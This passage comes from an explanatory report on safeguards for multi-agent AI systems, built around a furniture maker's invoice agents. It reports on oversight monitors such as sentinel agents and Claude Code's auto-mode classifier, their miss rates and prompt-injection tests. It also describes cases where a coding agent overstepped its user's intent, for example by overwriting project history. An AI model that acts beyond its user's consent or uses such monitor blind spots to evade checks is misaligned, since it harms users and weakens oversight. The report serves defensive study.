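AgentSpec and ShieldAgent each guard the actions of a single agent. When several agents write in a shared space, one false or malicious message can reach all of them, and a pattern may appear only across many messages. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) proposes separate agents that inspect this traffic and report to a coordinator, which can cut off a misbehaving participant. A sentinel that every message must pass through can block a message before delivery, but it adds a delay. A sentinel that only listens adds no delay and can observe the most traffic, but other agents may have read a message before it raises an alert.

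Gosmar and Dahl built the listening version and tested it on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. Using Gemma 4 12B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, it caught 419 of the 500 attacks and flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages. Four fixed text patterns caught only 130 attacks, but the researchers had written many of the attacks to evade such patterns. The test didn't cover collusion or other behaviour that involves several agents, and detecting such behaviour is a major reason for having a sentinel.

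The test is also relevant to how a gate should combine rules with a model. When either the patterns or Gemma could raise an alarm, the patterns added 27 false alarms and caught nothing Gemma had missed. Gosmar and Dahl then let only the two most precise patterns act alone and left every other message to Gemma. This combination did exactly as well as Gemma alone, and 89 messages needed no model call. A rule should therefore decide by itself only if it is very rarely wrong. The furniture maker's duplicate rule probably qualifies, but a rule that blocked every invoice containing the word "urgent" would not.

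Gemma took about nine seconds per message on a laptop, which Gosmar and Dahl consider too slow for blocking interactive traffic. That delay would not matter for an invoice due in thirty days.

### A gate in daily use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve each of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a model gives most of these approvals instead. Read-only tools run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo them. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them.

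The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. A second stage reasons about the same material only if the first blocks the action, which saves computation. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. However, the full system also missed more of the actions it should have blocked. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6 per cent and the full system missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9 and 30 per cent. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, the full system missed 5.7 per cent.

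In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, it treated a user's instruction to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. It could misread the workshop manager's question about delivery in the same way. Under the classifier's instructions, a question such as "can we fix this?" authorises nothing, but Anthropic reports that it has found no wording that solves the problem without doing more harm than good.

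The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This keeps the agent's justifications and any instructions hidden in documents from influencing the verdict. Adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse on cases of overreach. But if an agent cancels job 4471 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. A payment gate can't work this way, because it has to compare the amount with something. The furniture maker's gate fetches the purchase order itself, so it doesn't depend on what the payment agent retrieved.

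Delegation needs an extra check because, when one agent hands a task to another, its instruction replaces the user's message. Everything in the task then looks authorised to a classifier monitoring the second agent. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It runs the classifier again on the second agent's actions when the results come back, but at that point the classifier can only attach a warning.

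When the validator refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the job. A false alarm therefore does little harm, because it usually leads to just one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks the user, or shuts down if no user is present.

There is little outside evidence on the classifier. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about running computer systems, in which auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. This result is weak evidence about ordinary use, where few requests are so unclear, but it is consistent with Anthropic's account of where the classifier fails. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired,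 tested both products against prompt injection. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and 5.8 per cent with Auto-review. None of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode, but recent Claude models resisted almost all of them without auto mode too, so the comparison mainly reflects the models. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

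### When people stop reading the prompts

A common objection to gates is that users who are prompted every few minutes tire of it, learn to click "approve" out of habit, and then turn the prompts off. There is good evidence for this, though most of it comes from Anthropic, which offers a product as the remedy. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

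An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after they had answered fifty or more prompts. People protecting their own files might do better, since the testers had nothing of their own at risk, but this does not easily explain the decline over a session.

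Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups of users.

The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so people may still judge some of an agent's proposals well. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to form an opinion about. This is a reason for the furniture maker to let the rules settle routine invoices and ask accounts only about unusual ones, with the evidence attached. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

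### Permitted steps, harmful sequence

Even a careful reviewer can approve every step and still get a bad result. Suppose the timber supplier sends a reminder for the €4,150 and its software gives the reminder a new invoice number. The amount matches the order, the account is on file, and the ledger has no payment under that number. All three rules pass, and the furniture maker pays twice. A rule that compares the order total with everything already paid on the order would catch this, because it checks the payment history as well as the proposed call.

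Other sequences involve more than one agent. If the company adds an agent that maintains supplier records, an impostor's letter about "our new bank details" may lead that agent to change the supplier's account on file. A week later, the payment agent pays that account. Both actions are part of the agents' normal jobs, so a gate on either agent alone would find nothing wrong. To catch the fraud, the payment gate has to check whether the account changed recently and whether anyone confirmed the change with the supplier.

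Existing tools can express some of this. AgentSpec's conditions can refer to earlier steps in a run. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which enforces rules about order, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening the account. It intervenes while the model is still writing a tool call and steers the model to a permitted call. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and task completion rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. But the survey finds that checks during execution give guarantees only for single steps or short stretches, and it lists interactions between agents as an open problem.

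Blocking alone can also leave the task unfinished. In one study of agents handling customer transactions, a gate stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5 per cent of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because blocked agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most important finding about enforcement in their survey, but caution that it comes from a single study. Agent-C may have avoided the problem because it gave the agent a permitted action in place of the forbidden one. The payment agent also needs a permitted alternative, such as a call that places the invoice on hold and notifies accounts.

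## How much do validators help, and which errors do they miss?

The furniture maker's validator can approve a wrong record, which is a false acceptance, or reject a correct one, which is a false rejection. Its value depends on how often it makes each mistake and how often the reader agent is wrong.

### One check, and a second

Let *c* be the share of the reader agent's records that are correct, *s* the probability that the validator accepts a correct record, and *f* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Of all the records, a share *cs* is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *c*)*f* is wrong and accepted. The correct share of the accepted work is therefore

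*cs* / (*cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*).

With illustrative values of *c* = 0.80, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.30, the validator accepts 76 of the 80 correct records in a batch of 100 and 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so 92.7 per cent of the records it accepts are correct. It rejects the other 18, including 4 correct ones.

A second validator with the same rates could check the records that the first one accepted. If its errors are independent, meaning that it is no more likely to accept a wrong record because the first validator did, it accepts 72.2 correct records and 1.8 wrong ones, and the share of accepted records that are correct rises to 97.6 per cent. If it repeats the first validator's verdicts, the company pays for two checks and the share stays at 92.7 per cent. Three validators could also vote on each record.

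| Arrangement | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Correct share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validator | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| One validator | 95% | 30% | 92.7% |
| Two that always agree | 95% | 30% | 92.7% |
| Two independent, both must approve | 90.3% | 9% | 97.6% |
| Three independent, majority decides | 99.3% | 21.6% | 94.8% |

A majority vote of three validators mainly keeps correct records from being rejected. It rejects fewer than 1 in 100 correct records but still accepts more than a fifth of the wrong ones. For payments, where a wrong transfer usually costs more than a delay, requiring both of two validators to approve works better and takes one fewer check.

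The validator's usefulness also depends on the worker's accuracy. If the reader agent is right 99 times in 100, the single validator raises the correct share only from 99 to 99.7 per cent, and about 88 per cent of the records it refuses are correct. Someone in accounts who keeps finding that refused records are correct may start approving them without checking, much as users of coding agents do with permission prompts.

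### What retries do

Under the simplest assumptions, sending work back until it passes increases how much work is delivered but doesn't reduce the proportion of errors in it. Each attempt passes with probability *a* = *cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*, here 0.82. The probability that the *n*th attempt is the first to pass and its record is correct is (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹*cs*. Summed over all attempts, this is *cs*/*a*, or 92.7 per cent, the same as without retries. Allowing up to three attempts raises the share of invoices with an accepted record from 82 to 99.4 per cent, with the same proportion of errors among those records.

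This assumes that attempts are independent and the rates stay constant. In practice, some invoices are harder than others. Suppose the reader agent misreads the same 20 invoices out of 100 every time, and the validator judges each attempt afresh. The probability that the validator accepts a wrong record within three attempts is then 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. The correct share of accepted work falls to 85.9 per cent. With unlimited retries it falls to 80 per cent, the same as with no validator. The orchestrator can prevent this by keeping a list of refused answers and not submitting the same one twice.

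A validator that gives useful reasons should have the opposite effect, by improving later attempts. But retries can't correct wrong records that the validator has already accepted. It accepted six the first time, so even if every later attempt were correct, the share of correct records would reach only 94 per cent.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The rise from 92.7 to 97.6 per cent came entirely from assuming that errors are independent, and the evidence goes against that assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if models picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions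 have ten options, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

This number matters directly to a validator that works out its own answer and compares, because it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. If the validator errs on half of the questions the worker gets wrong, and their wrong answers to Helm's questions match only by chance, *f* would be about 0.17 and 95.8 per cent of the accepted work in the example would be correct. If their wrong answers match 60 per cent of the time, *f* is 0.30 and the correct share is back at 92.7 per cent.

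Even independent models wouldn't pick wrong answers at random, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, including to people. That might explain part of the agreement. The furniture maker still has a problem, though, because its validator needs to catch tempting misreadings.

Using a validator from another company helps less than one might hope. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' regressions, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which was recorded only for Hugging Face, raised it by 7.6. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than a shared developer. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others on errors about 5.5 points more often, and pairs of accurate models agreed more still. Even a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no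 publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed.

Most of those models are now old, but newer results look similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and found that, on the questions they got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote didn't always select it. The paper concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding them in the legal sources. That goes somewhat beyond the comparison, which doesn't rule out a vote that gives the better models more weight, though setting the weights would require some marked answers to identify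 those models.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested gave wrong answers to 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in the test set MMLU-Pro. Independent errors would almost never produce a question that all 37 models get wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23 per cent would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23 per cent to 100 per cent. Where all 37 chose the same answer, the answer key may be wrong, so the number of questions that every model really gets wrong may be below 160.

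### Judges that favour similar models

Earlier research had found that models rate their own outputs too highly, and the usual remedy is to have a different model do the judging. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether that is enough. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't merely reflect accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent even if they have nothing in common, so 82 per cent agreement means nothing. An existing measure, error consistency, takes the agreement above that level as a fraction of the most that was possible:

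*k* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ),

where *c*ₒ is the observed agreement and *c*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If the two models agreed on 91 per cent of questions, *k* would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to every option. They call the result CAPA.

They then had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. The judges had no answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge will resemble good models. But with the accuracy of the marked model held constant, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge.

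The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 per cent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which has an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 per cent. The judge overrated both models, and overrated Qwen2.5-7B by enough to reverse their ranking.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same problem when they used a model's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their errors as correct whenever it shared them. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong itself. A weak validator checking a strong worker therefore also produces false rejections. The researchers recommend measuring the error rates of each pair of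 judge and worker against known answers, which for the furniture maker would be a few hundred invoices that someone has already settled.

As models improve, a validator's mistakes may become more like those of the model it checks. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. They describe this as a correlation. It also comes from multiple-choice questions, where a shared error is easy to recognise, and agents with tools and documents may not show it to the same degree. A validator that opens the purchase order, for example, doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training.

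### Voting and discussion

Agents that disagree can also debate. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasons and may revise its own, usually over several rounds, in the hope that a good argument will win. A much simpler method is self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times and a program takes the most common answer. In the scaling study, Kim, Gu and colleagues cite work by Smit and others in which debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, and whether it did better depended heavily on the task and the settings.

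Discussion destroys whatever independence the agents had. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from teams that had to put probabilities on a set of markets. In one, agents criticising each other's estimates talked a correct minority out of its view. In another, agents that were supposed to reach a consensus drifted to the midpoint between their estimates. These are single cases that were chosen as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often debate goes wrong.

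*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached almost total consensus and corrected hardly any errors along the way, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that more capable models write more persuasive justifications, so the agents that read them are more inclined to defer. The order in which agents spoke still mattered in larger models. If these findings hold up, a team of strong models could be especially likely to settle on whatever the first speaker said.

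If the furniture maker uses two validators, each should record its verdict before it sees the other's. A conversation afterwards may still help to explain a disagreement, but the orchestrator should treat the original disagreement as a reason to ask a person, even if the validators later agree.

### Checks inside whole workflows

Multiple-choice tests can show whether models share errors, but not what validators do in a running workflow. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examined more than 1,600 traces from seven systems and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups, a classification called MAST. Faults in system design, such as vague assignments, made up 44.2 per cent of failures, misunderstandings between agents 32.3 per cent, and verification failures 23.5 per cent. The verification failures were runs that ended too early (6.2 per cent of all failures),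 missing or incomplete checks (8.2 per cent), and cases where the system checked the work but approved something wrong (9.1 per cent).

Many of the verifiers made only superficial checks and did not test whether the actual goal was met. The furniture maker's validator would have the same flaw if it checked only that the amount is a positive number. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the task's overall goal, success improved by 15.6 per cent.

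Better validators could save more or fewer runs than the 23.5 per cent figure suggests. They could save more because a vague assignment counts as a design fault, but a final check against the customer's original request might still catch the bad result. They could save fewer because a check can fail even when no better one was available. Whether a validator could have saved a particular run depends on what evidence it could have accessed.

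*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to agents that carry out investigations. Incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other type of fault. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. The figures were 83 and 43 per cent with Kimi K2, and 94 and 50 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since an agent that submits a wrong answer has usually approved it at some point. But half of the successful runs with GPT-OSS-120B also contained a faulty check, so this model, the weakest of the three, got little information from its own verification.

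A validator can also find a fault without affecting the outcome. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the classification to agents that work for different parties and keep their information private. Its list of verification failures includes "detection without consequence" and acting on corroboration that no one has checked, a problem it rates as more acute when agents belong to different parties. For example, the furniture maker's agent might ask the supplier's agent to confirm a bank account and receive a yes, but the supplier's agent may have copied the account from the same forged letter. An agent inside the company could at least look the letter up.

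The best-known figures on layout come from the scaling study by Kim, Gu and colleagues. They report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and a program combined their outputs, and still grew by a factor of 4.4 when an orchestrator received the work first. They attribute the difference to all work passing through the orchestrator, which can catch errors before combining the results. But an orchestrator also divides the job and decides what each worker sees, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

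The same study gives a reason why findings from simple tests don't carry over to long tasks. On short programming problems, where each agent gives one answer, adding agents steadily improves the score, and voting cancels some of the errors. In a long task, an early error changes what later agents see and do, so all of the answers may depend on it by the time the agents vote. On one market question in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a chain of agents gave a confident probability although no later agent had checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

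### A stopping rule with a known error rate

A validator's error rates are therefore unknown to the developer and probably worse than hoped. The developer can measure them and set the threshold accordingly. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for validators that score a worker's progress after every step. The method works with scores from any source and decides after each step whether to stop the run as a likely failure.

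A simple cut-off, such as stopping whenever the score falls below 0.05, doesn't work well. The validator can raise a false alarm at every step, so a long run is more likely to trigger one. A cut-off can also fail when the scores are perfectly calibrated, meaning that 5 per cent of runs scored at 0.05 succeed. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example with only one step. Scaled to 20,000 runs, it has 19,800 that score 0.005 and 200 that score 0.5. If the scores are calibrated, 99 runs in the large group succeed and 100 in the small one. A rule that stops only runs scoring below 0.01 would still stop 99 of the 199 runs that would have succeeded.

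*E-valuator* treats the decision as a statistical test. The null hypothesis, which the test keeps unless there is enough evidence against it, is that the run will end in a correct output. A false alarm therefore means stopping a run that would have succeeded, and the error that the method controls is the false rejection. After step *t*, it computes

*M*ₜ = *p*₀(*S*₁, …, *S*ₜ) / *p*₁(*S*₁, …, *S*ₜ),

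where *S*₁ to *S*ₜ are the scores so far, *p*₀ is their probability density among runs that fail, and *p*₁ is their density among runs that succeed. Before any scores arrive, *M* is 1.

Suppose scores are either low or high, and each is independent of the ones before. In failing runs, 60 per cent of scores are low, compared with 20 per cent in successful runs. Each low score multiplies *M* by 3 (60 per cent divided by 20), and each high score by 0.5 (40 per cent divided by 80). The sequence low, low, high, low, low takes *M* through 3, 9, 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5. If the developer will tolerate false alarms on at most α = 5 per cent of successful runs, the threshold is 1/α = 20, and the run stops after the fifth step.

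The threshold works because, in a successful run, *M* behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A low score, which triples *M*, comes up one time in five, and a high score, which halves it, comes up four times in five. Since 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, *M* stays the same on average from one step to the next. Suppose many gamblers each start such a game with €1 and leave if they reach €20. Their average holding stays at €1, but it would be higher if more than one in twenty left with €20. So at most 5 per cent ever reach €20, however long they play. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. It means the validator can check after every step and still raise a false alarm in at most 5 per cent of successful runs.

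The true densities are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio from calibration data, which are past runs with their scores and a label for whether the final output was correct. For each step, they fit a simple statistical model that predicts success from the scores up to that point, and convert its prediction into a ratio. An estimated ratio isn't exactly a fair game, so the guarantee for the 1/α threshold no longer holds. In their experiments, a variant of that threshold exceeded the permitted rate on several datasets.

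The May 2026 version therefore also sets the threshold from the data. It sets aside half of the calibration runs and records the highest value *M* reached in each successful one. It then chooses a threshold high enough that, with a stated confidence, no more than a share α of future successful runs will cross it. For α = 5 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, this requires at least 59 successful runs in that half. With fewer, the threshold becomes infinite and the method never stops a run. In practice, a few hundred labelled runs were enough.

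On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several look-ups, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40 per cent, the method stopped 78 per cent of the failing runs and 31 per cent of the successful ones. Using the raw scores as a cut-off stopped 84 per cent of the failing runs but also 60 per cent of the successful ones, well above the 40 per cent limit. If 80 per cent of the work is correct before validation, the formula from the start of this section shows that 92.6 per cent of the work the method accepts is correct. That is almost the same as for the validator in the invoice example, but this method rejects nearly a third of the correct work.

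The validators in the *E-valuator* experiments produced poor scores, and no threshold can fix that. Given one successful and one failing run, they ranked them correctly between 59 and 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a set of mathematics problems, using *E-valuator* to stop runs early saved 16 per cent of the tokens but reduced the agent's accuracy from 57 to 49 per cent. The alternatives needed over 98 per cent of the tokens for comparable accuracy, so *E-valuator* performed best, but users may not want to lose that much accuracy for the tokens saved.

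For a payment, the furniture maker would rather limit false acceptances. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can do this by swapping the hypotheses, so that the null hypothesis is that the record is wrong. The validator then holds the record until the scores give enough evidence that it is right. The calibration data then have to include at least 59 wrong records. If the reader agent errs on one invoice in a hundred, finding that many means labelling about 5,900 invoices, and estimating the ratio takes about as many more. The guarantee also applies only to runs like those in the calibration set. It would lapse if the company changed the reader agent's model, and it would not cover forged invoices if the examples included none.

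### When a check pays for itself

Whether the validator is worth having depends on money as well as error rates. Let *L* be the average loss from a wrong payment, *h* the cost of having a person look at a refused record, and *k* the cost of running the check. The validator pays for itself if

(1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)*L* > *k* + *h*[*c*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)].

The left side is the loss the validator prevents, and the bracket is the share of records it refuses, rightly or wrongly. Suppose the reader agent is right 99 times in 100, human review costs €10 per refused record, and the check costs €0.10. With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.30, the validator is worth having if a wrong payment costs more than about €95 on average. Wrong payments on timber invoices probably cost more than that, but mistakes by an agent that sorts incoming mail into folders would not, because each one wastes only a minute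 of someone's time.

If the validator shares most of the reader agent's misreadings, so that *f* is 0.90, the break-even loss rises to about €605. The validator would still refuse just as many correct records but would catch hardly any wrong ones. If the validator compares the amount with the purchase order instead, *f* might be 0.01 and *s* 0.999, and the break-even loss falls to about €21. This comparison is much easier than reading the invoice, because the order gives the expected amount in a form that software can check. Goel and colleagues point out that AI oversight has shown most promise on tasks like this, where checking a solution is easier than producing one.

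The money spent on a validator could instead buy a better reader agent. A reader that was right 92.7 per cent of the time would match the accuracy of the validated records in the first example, and it would deliver all 100 records instead of 82. There is little evidence on which purchase is better, because the scaling study compared whole teams with single agents, with equal computation, and did not isolate the effect of a validator.

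For the €4,310 invoice, the open question is whether the workshop manager agreed to pay for express delivery. Spending more on the reader agent would not help, because a second model would read the same ambiguous message and, given the evidence on shared errors, would quite possibly make the same guess. Asking the manager, who knows the answer, costs about €10.

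## Which communication standards exist, and who uses them?

In the 1990s, researchers designed languages that made software agents state whether a message was a request or a question. The dispute over the €4,310 invoice was about this distinction, as it was unclear which of the two the workshop manager meant by "Could this come any sooner?" KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a US defence research programme early in the decade. FIPA ACL followed in 1997, published by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, which companies and research groups had founded to write standards for agents.

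### Messages with a stated purpose

In both languages, every message opens with a performative, a label for what the sender is doing by sending it, such as requesting, proposing or informing. The idea comes from the philosophy of language, which had pointed out that some sentences are actions (saying "I promise" makes a promise). In slightly simplified FIPA ACL, the manager's message could look like this:

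```
(request
  :sender    furniture-maker
  :receiver  timber-supplier
  :content   "(deliver order-7731 3-june)"
  :language  fipa-sl
  :ontology  timber-orders)
```

The `request` label means that the furniture maker wants the supplier to deliver by 3 June. With `query-if` and suitable content, the furniture maker would only be asking whether something is true, such as whether delivery by that date is possible. The last two lines specify the language of the content and the ontology, a shared vocabulary that defines terms such as "deliver". A program can act on this message without interpreting a sentence, but it couldn't determine who pays the €160 unless the vocabulary had a term for delivery charges and the sender used it.

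The labels help only if every agent uses them the same way. Early descriptions of KQML defined them loosely, and different teams built incompatible versions. FIPA tried to fix the meanings in formal logic. Under its definition, an agent may send an `inform` message only if it believes the content and doesn't think the receiver already has a view on it. But the receiver sees only the message, so it can't check what the sender believes. It also isn't obvious what "believes" means for a program that keeps delivery dates in a table.

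The computer scientist Munindar Singh therefore argued in 1998 that nobody could test from outside whether an agent complied with such a standard. He wanted to define the labels by public commitments instead. If the supplier proposes delivery by 3 June and the furniture maker accepts, the supplier is committed to delivering by that date, and anyone with the messages and the delivery note can check whether it did.

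Agents built on language models can work without performatives or a shared vocabulary, because the model interprets ordinary sentences. The supplier's agent would probably give a sensible answer to the manager's question even if nobody had defined "deliver" for it. But this reintroduces ambiguity, because two models may interpret the same sentence differently, and the software that transmits it can't detect the mismatch.

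*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 current protocols on three layers: how messages are transported, how they are structured, and how agents agree on their meaning. A2A mostly provides structure. Each message has a field for whether the client or the remote agent sent it, but none for whether it is a request or a proposal. Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, calls A2A "the syntactic layer" in the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) and says richer semantics still have to be built. The current standards specify less about meaning than FIPA did, which may be part of why companies have found them easier to adopt.

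### How MCP and A2A developed

The present standards began with a more practical problem, the work of connecting every system to every other. Getting agents from ten different frameworks to work together takes 45 separate connectors, one for each pair, but only ten implementations of a common protocol. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 as a common protocol for connecting agents to their tools, and large model companies and cloud providers soon built it into their own products.

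Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025, with more than 50 partner companies, to do the same for connections between agents. On 23 June it handed the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects. IBM had its own candidate, the Agent Communication Protocol, which merged into A2A in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. It added signed Agent Cards and a way for two agents to settle which version they will use. (The Agent Card is the file in which an A2A agent states its skills, its address and how to log in.)

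On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, to which Anthropic had donated MCP in December 2025. The change of ownership was limited, because the Linux Foundation, which already hosted A2A, also hosts the Agentic AI Foundation. A2A Protocol's announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), lists A2A as a "Growth Stage" project there. Axios, in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), commented that open standards could make it easier to mix agents and tools from different providers.

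The foundation argues for neutral ownership on the grounds that competitors will build on a protocol only if none of them controls it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer A2A on their cloud platforms, which fits the argument, although the foundation has an interest in making it. Neutral ownership has not made the protocol stable. Version 0.3 changed the standard address of the Agent Card in July 2025, and version 1.0 rearranged the card's contents. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, warns that a client written for version 0.3 will immediately fail to read a 1.0 card. A company that adopted A2A in its first year has therefore had to update its software or support both layouts.

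For one invoice, the furniture maker's payment agent might look up the ledger through MCP and then ask the supplier's agent for a missing delivery note through A2A. An Agentic AI Foundation guide gives a similar example, in which a manager's agent checks the stock of an ingredient through MCP and orders more from a supplier's agent through A2A. The supplier's agent may take several turns over the order and suggest a substitute, whereas a simple tool call returns a result. Developers can sometimes choose either protocol, since a simple A2A skill could also be an MCP tool, and the same system can offer both.

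### Bringing an identity, or inventing a protocol

ANP, the Agent Network Protocol, has much the same purpose as A2A. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) groups the two as protocols for collaboration between agents from different providers. They differ in how agents that have not interacted before make contact. An A2A agent's card lists the login methods the agent accepts, and a client often has to get a key or an account from the agent's operator first. An ANP agent instead identifies itself with its own decentralised identifier, an address that leads to a document containing the agent's public keys. The other side can use these keys to check the agent's signature.

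The two companies then need neither a common login provider nor an account with each other. If the furniture maker found a new timber merchant, its agent could introduce itself the same day. The term "decentralised" is slightly overstated, though, because ANP's own type of identifier places the document on a web domain, and whoever takes over the domain can take over the identity. Verifying the merchant's identifier also doesn't confirm that it has timber to sell.

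Agora, proposed by Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, leaves more to the agents. They begin in free text, which can express anything, because a fixed format covers only what its designers foresaw. For exchanges they repeat often, they switch to a fixed format, which is faster and cheaper than having a model read every message.

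Suppose the furniture maker's agent asks the supplier's agent every day which invoices are still open. After a few days, one of them proposes a protocol document, a short text saying that each question contains a customer number and each answer lists invoice numbers and amounts. If the other agrees, each agent's model writes a small program to handle these messages. From then on, the agents exchange data in that format, with a code that identifies the document, and neither needs to call its model. If something unexpected comes up, such as a disputed invoice, they return to free text.

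In a demonstration with 100 agents, Marro and colleagues reported that this cost about a fifth as much as using free text throughout. The saving depends on how often the agents repeat the same kind of exchange, so a company that writes to each supplier twice a year would gain little. The method also adds a new source of error. If one model takes "amount" to include VAT and the other doesn't, each will write its own reading into its program, and every later message will carry the mistake. But such a program is easier to test than a model that interprets each message afresh.

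### Adopted standards and drafts

People call all of these protocols standards, though the degree of agreement behind them varies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardise the internet and the web, wrote some of the older standards that agent protocols depend on, but they did not write MCP or A2A.

| Specification | Who is responsible | Status |
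|---|---|---|
| Fixed web addresses for files such as the Agent Card (RFC 8615) | IETF | Adopted standard, 2019 |
| Decentralised identifiers | W3C | Adopted standard, 2022 |
| MCP and A2A | Agentic AI Foundation | Published industry specifications |
| ANP | Its open-source developers | Published specification, under discussion in a W3C community group |
| Agora | Its researchers | Research proposal |
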